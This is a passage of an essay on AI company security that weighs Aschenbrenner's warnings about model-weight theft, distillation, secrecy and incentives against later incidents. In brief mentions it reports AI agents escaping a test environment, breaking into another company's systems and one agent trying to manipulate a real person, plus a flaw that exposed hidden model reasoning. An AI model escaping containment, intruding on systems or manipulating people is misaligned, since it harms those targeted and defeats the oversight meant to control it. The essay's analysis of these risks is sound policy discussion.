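The silence better supports a narrower worry, that outsiders will not hear about failures in time to act. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A month earlier, Nolan (2026) had reported that some OpenAI employees knew about the hijacking of the German website for weeks before Reuters revealed it.

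### It punished the person who warned

OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his dismissal. He says he would have received a lesser penalty if he hadn't already had a formal warning over his memo. If that is true, the company dismissed him at least partly because of the memo.

Future safety depends most on whether other employees still speak up and whether managers listen. In 2026, the two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring, but the executives put the release schedule first. This episode is better evidence for the pessimists than the firing, because the warning is well documented and the models were far more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2023.

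### So it will fail when the stakes are higher

This conclusion assumes that a company's habits stay the same as its products become more dangerous. OpenAI may have guarded its forum lightly in 2023 because it thought a leak would do little harm. According to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, in August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra, tightened security and paused some internal use because the model might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, called some of these decisions "costly" because they slowed the company's own development. But OpenAI made them after the attack on Hugging Face, so they are stronger evidence that it responds to a serious incident than that it would act before one.

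The same article describes a case that fits the pessimists' view better. Researchers found a flaw that could let customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind extract the hidden reasoning of the companies' models, which is valuable for distillation. Somebody first reported the flaw in May 2026, and the companies had apparently done nothing about it by August. The researchers found signs that Chinese developers had used such reasoning to improve two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, though they called the evidence "suggestive but inconclusive".

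The distillation campaign that OpenAI disclosed that September also extracted hidden reasoning, and it had begun by early July. If the campaign relied on the same flaw, fixing the flaw quickly might have prevented it.

Attackers also improve, so a company could strengthen its security every year and still lose its model weights to a state willing to spend a billion dollars to steal them. Carelessness makes such a theft easier, but even a very careful company could fail to prevent it.

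A few notorious cases can't show how often AI companies' security fails, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attacks they stopped or how many warnings they acted on.

### From theft to catastrophe

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that he thought the theft of a model's weights could contribute to a catastrophe, partly because the thief could strip out the model's safeguards. He argued that if a future model could invent new weapons of mass destruction, those weapons would soon spread to dozens of rogue states.

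He was even more worried about losing time. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make progress much faster, which is known as an intelligence explosion. If China stole such a system just before that point, it could start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. Both countries would then be tempted to skip safety precautions to stay ahead.

Aschenbrenner thought that if the United States had a lead of one or two years, it would have time for perhaps six extra months of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He thought a lead of only one or two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right".

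For this to happen, the stolen model has to be good enough to automate research, and the thief needs enough chips to run many copies of it. The leading developer also has to be willing to use its extra time for safety. That last assumption is doubtful, because a company that put its schedule ahead of better monitoring in 2026 might do the same with a two-year lead.

Poor security could also cause a disaster even if nobody steals anything. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to build and test powerful models on isolated computers so that a misbehaving model could not escape. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

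Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that weights did not yet matter much, since stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China. He worried more about the methods, and predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody has publicly shown that such a leak happened, though a theft of ideas may leave no trace. Dubach's May 2026 review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics.

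### Would a theft do much harm?

Daniela Amodei said in June 2024 that the theft of Anthropic's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful, which was a reasonable view at the time. The Times noted that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Amodei acknowledged that a stolen model might help "a bad actor down the road", but called this "really speculative". She and Aschenbrenner more or less agreed about the harm that could come from stolen weights of that generation of models.

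Her answer does not apply to the best models of 2026. OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. It ran those tests with the safeguards off, and someone who stole the model could turn them off too.

The harm a theft adds also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, estimated that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about 8.1 months behind the leading closed models in biology, Transformer reported. Kimi K3 refused only 26.9 per cent of hazardous biology requests, while the top closed models refused more than 90 per cent. On these figures, someone seeking help with a biological weapon would gain roughly eight months by stealing a leading model instead of waiting for the next Kimi. That gain would matter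 more if defenders needed the time to prepare, and it would be smaller if the lead shrank. The gain may also be quite different for hacking.

### Rivals who don't need to steal

A competitor can catch up by distilling a leading model, hiring its developers' staff or working out the same methods on its own. In *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, expected that if artificial general intelligence arrived soon, other Western and perhaps Chinese developers would have it within a year of the first. Even perfect protection against theft would then preserve the first developer's lead for less than a year.

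Aschenbrenner could reply that most of a year is what he wants, because he fears a lead of only weeks. But a company that secures its weights may still lose that time if it lets competitors distil its models.

Distillation may also spread dangerous abilities more widely than espionage does. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* warned that Chinese developers had much worse safety practices than American ones and tended to release their weights, which anybody can download. An intelligence service that stole a model would have reason to guard it, because it would not want terrorists to have it.

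The Apollo researcher used this point to defend imperfect security. A company that can stop criminals but not China has still reduced the number of groups that might misuse its model.

### What secrecy costs

Strict security would slow AI safety research. Much of this research consists of probing the strongest available model to see how it responds to different kinds of training, or to find holes in the systems that monitor it. The Apollo researcher thought strict security might slow this work even more than it slowed work on new models. People who study the inner workings of models might be unable to take enough data out of a secure network, because the data could reveal too much about the weights.

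Some security measures also create new security risks. A company can write its own tools to avoid malicious code from outside suppliers, but a new tool with few users is likely to contain more undiscovered flaws than a popular public one. The researcher still called all these drawbacks "a minimal price to pay" for anyone building technology that might do extreme harm.

Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent shows both the benefit and the drawback of secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check his measurement against. The German project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considered a decisive mistake.

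Secrecy helped the Allies by keeping an enemy from correcting its error, but it could also keep a company from correcting its own, such as a mistaken belief that a model was safe. One reader of Transformer's article made a related point about the reasoning of AI models. Companies hide it to prevent distillation, which also stops outsiders from using it to check whether a model is misbehaving.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by keeping its weights and training methods secret while publishing its safety tests and telling the public about break-ins.

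*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a contest between nations, as Aschenbrenner does, helps create the dangerous world he describes. If the United States treats AI as a decisive weapon, China has more reason to spy and to hurry. This is a good argument against talk of a race, but a weaker one against better security, since a company has to keep out criminals and terrorists even if relations with China are friendly. The United States has also been slower to treat AI as a military secret than Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach pointed to commercial deals and looser export controls as evidence.

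### Suspecting people by nationality

Fear of foreign spies can easily turn into suspicion of foreign colleagues. Aschenbrenner said that someone in OpenAI's human resources department called his worry about Chinese Communist Party spying racist. As he described it, the memo was about the Chinese government's capabilities and OpenAI's defences. A company has to be able to discuss those subjects without treating a Chinese engineer as a likely agent of that government.

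The Star explained that US and California law forbids OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality. Rejecting people on that basis would also deprive AI companies of many good researchers, because by some measures China produces almost half of the world's best.

Screening by nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Nearly everyone it singles out is innocent, and it misses citizens who need money or resent their employer. Aschenbrenner himself said he had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had tried to recruit almost everyone named on a paper about Google's Gemini model, regardless of nationality.

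The arrest of a Saudi engineer over the recorder in OpenAI's conference room may make it more tempting to judge people by their origins, although no court has convicted him. Controls that apply to everybody avoid this problem. For example, if two people must approve each copy of a model's weights, the company doesn't have to guess which of them might be disloyal.

### Speed against security

AsiaOne reported that Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, thought AI leaders were choosing speed over security "even from our greatest national adversaries". He attributed this to competition, which could lead companies to make that choice without anyone being foolish or indifferent.

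Aschenbrenner made the same point with numbers. If security slows a company's research by 10 per cent, after a year the company is about five weeks behind competitors that did nothing. The country is also delayed by five weeks, but it benefits overall if the security prevents thefts that would have cut its lead by more than that. Each company bears the full burden of its own security, while much of the benefit goes to others.

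Aschenbrenner exaggerated the benefit of better security when he compared keeping 90 per cent of America's progress as an advantage with keeping none of it, because a thief without enough chips cannot use everything it steals. But even if the benefit is smaller, a company's interests can differ from its country's.

He also noted that some private firms guard secrets very well. Employees at quantitative trading firms could give away their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep it. However, a trading firm loses its own money when a secret gets out. An AI developer whose weights leak may lose some business, but if somebody uses the stolen model in an attack, most of the harm falls on other people.

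Neglecting cheap security fixes suggests that a company is careless, while knowingly deciding against an expensive protection suggests a deliberate trade-off.

Anthropic has described its choice as a trade-off between security and speed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of its 2026 safety policy, said that stopping states from stealing model weights would take "extreme" measures that seemed "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". GovAI reported that Anthropic's old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered costly protections or even a pause.

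In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't really promised to pause if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes. Another thought that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to give up important protections, it should tell everyone so as loudly as it could. Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI down had fallen "well short" of what he had hoped.

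The decision about the 2026 emails also looks deliberate, since OpenAI's executives reportedly considered the warning before choosing the schedule. The unrepaired flaw in the hidden reasoning looks more like carelessness, unless it was much harder to fix than it sounds. The 2023 intrusion could have resulted from either a deliberate choice or carelessness, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what would have prevented it.

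Organizations can rush even without a profit motive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, admitted that it had not put fine-grained enough controls on its own tests, and an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person as a result. The institute said it had given priority to building harder tests because models were improving so fast.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI companies deliberately accept risk where protection is expensive and are sometimes careless about cheaper repairs. The deliberate risk-taking is not much more comforting than the carelessness. Executives can judge the danger accurately and still accept more of it than the public would, because the public bears most of the harm. But they would probably improve security if their companies stood to lose more from neglecting it.

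### What customers and laws could change

Most customers have little reason to penalise a developer for failing to protect its model's weights. They care about their own conversations and payment details, and ChatGPT would work just as well after somebody copied its weights. Large customers such as banks and governments have more influence. A defence ministry could refuse to buy from any developer that had not let independent specialists test its systems by attacking them.

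Investors may soon have a stronger interest in security. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been planning to sell shares to the public. AsiaOne's report noted that extra security could complicate those plans by slowing the companies' work. But once listed, each company would have to announce any theft that mattered to investors, even if nobody was hurt. The fall in its share price would give executives a reason to prevent another theft.

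The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for mandatory breach disclosure, penalties for negligent security and regular independent audits. The penalties would have to depend on negligence, because penalizing the theft itself would give companies a reason not to detect it. Audits would help with the problem GovAI described, because an outsider loses nothing by declaring a model dangerous.

A law could also require every developer to accept the same delay, so that no American company fell behind another by being careful. If security slowed American research by 10 per cent, foreign competitors would still gain about five weeks a year, unless they lost more time than that because better security kept them from stealing methods.
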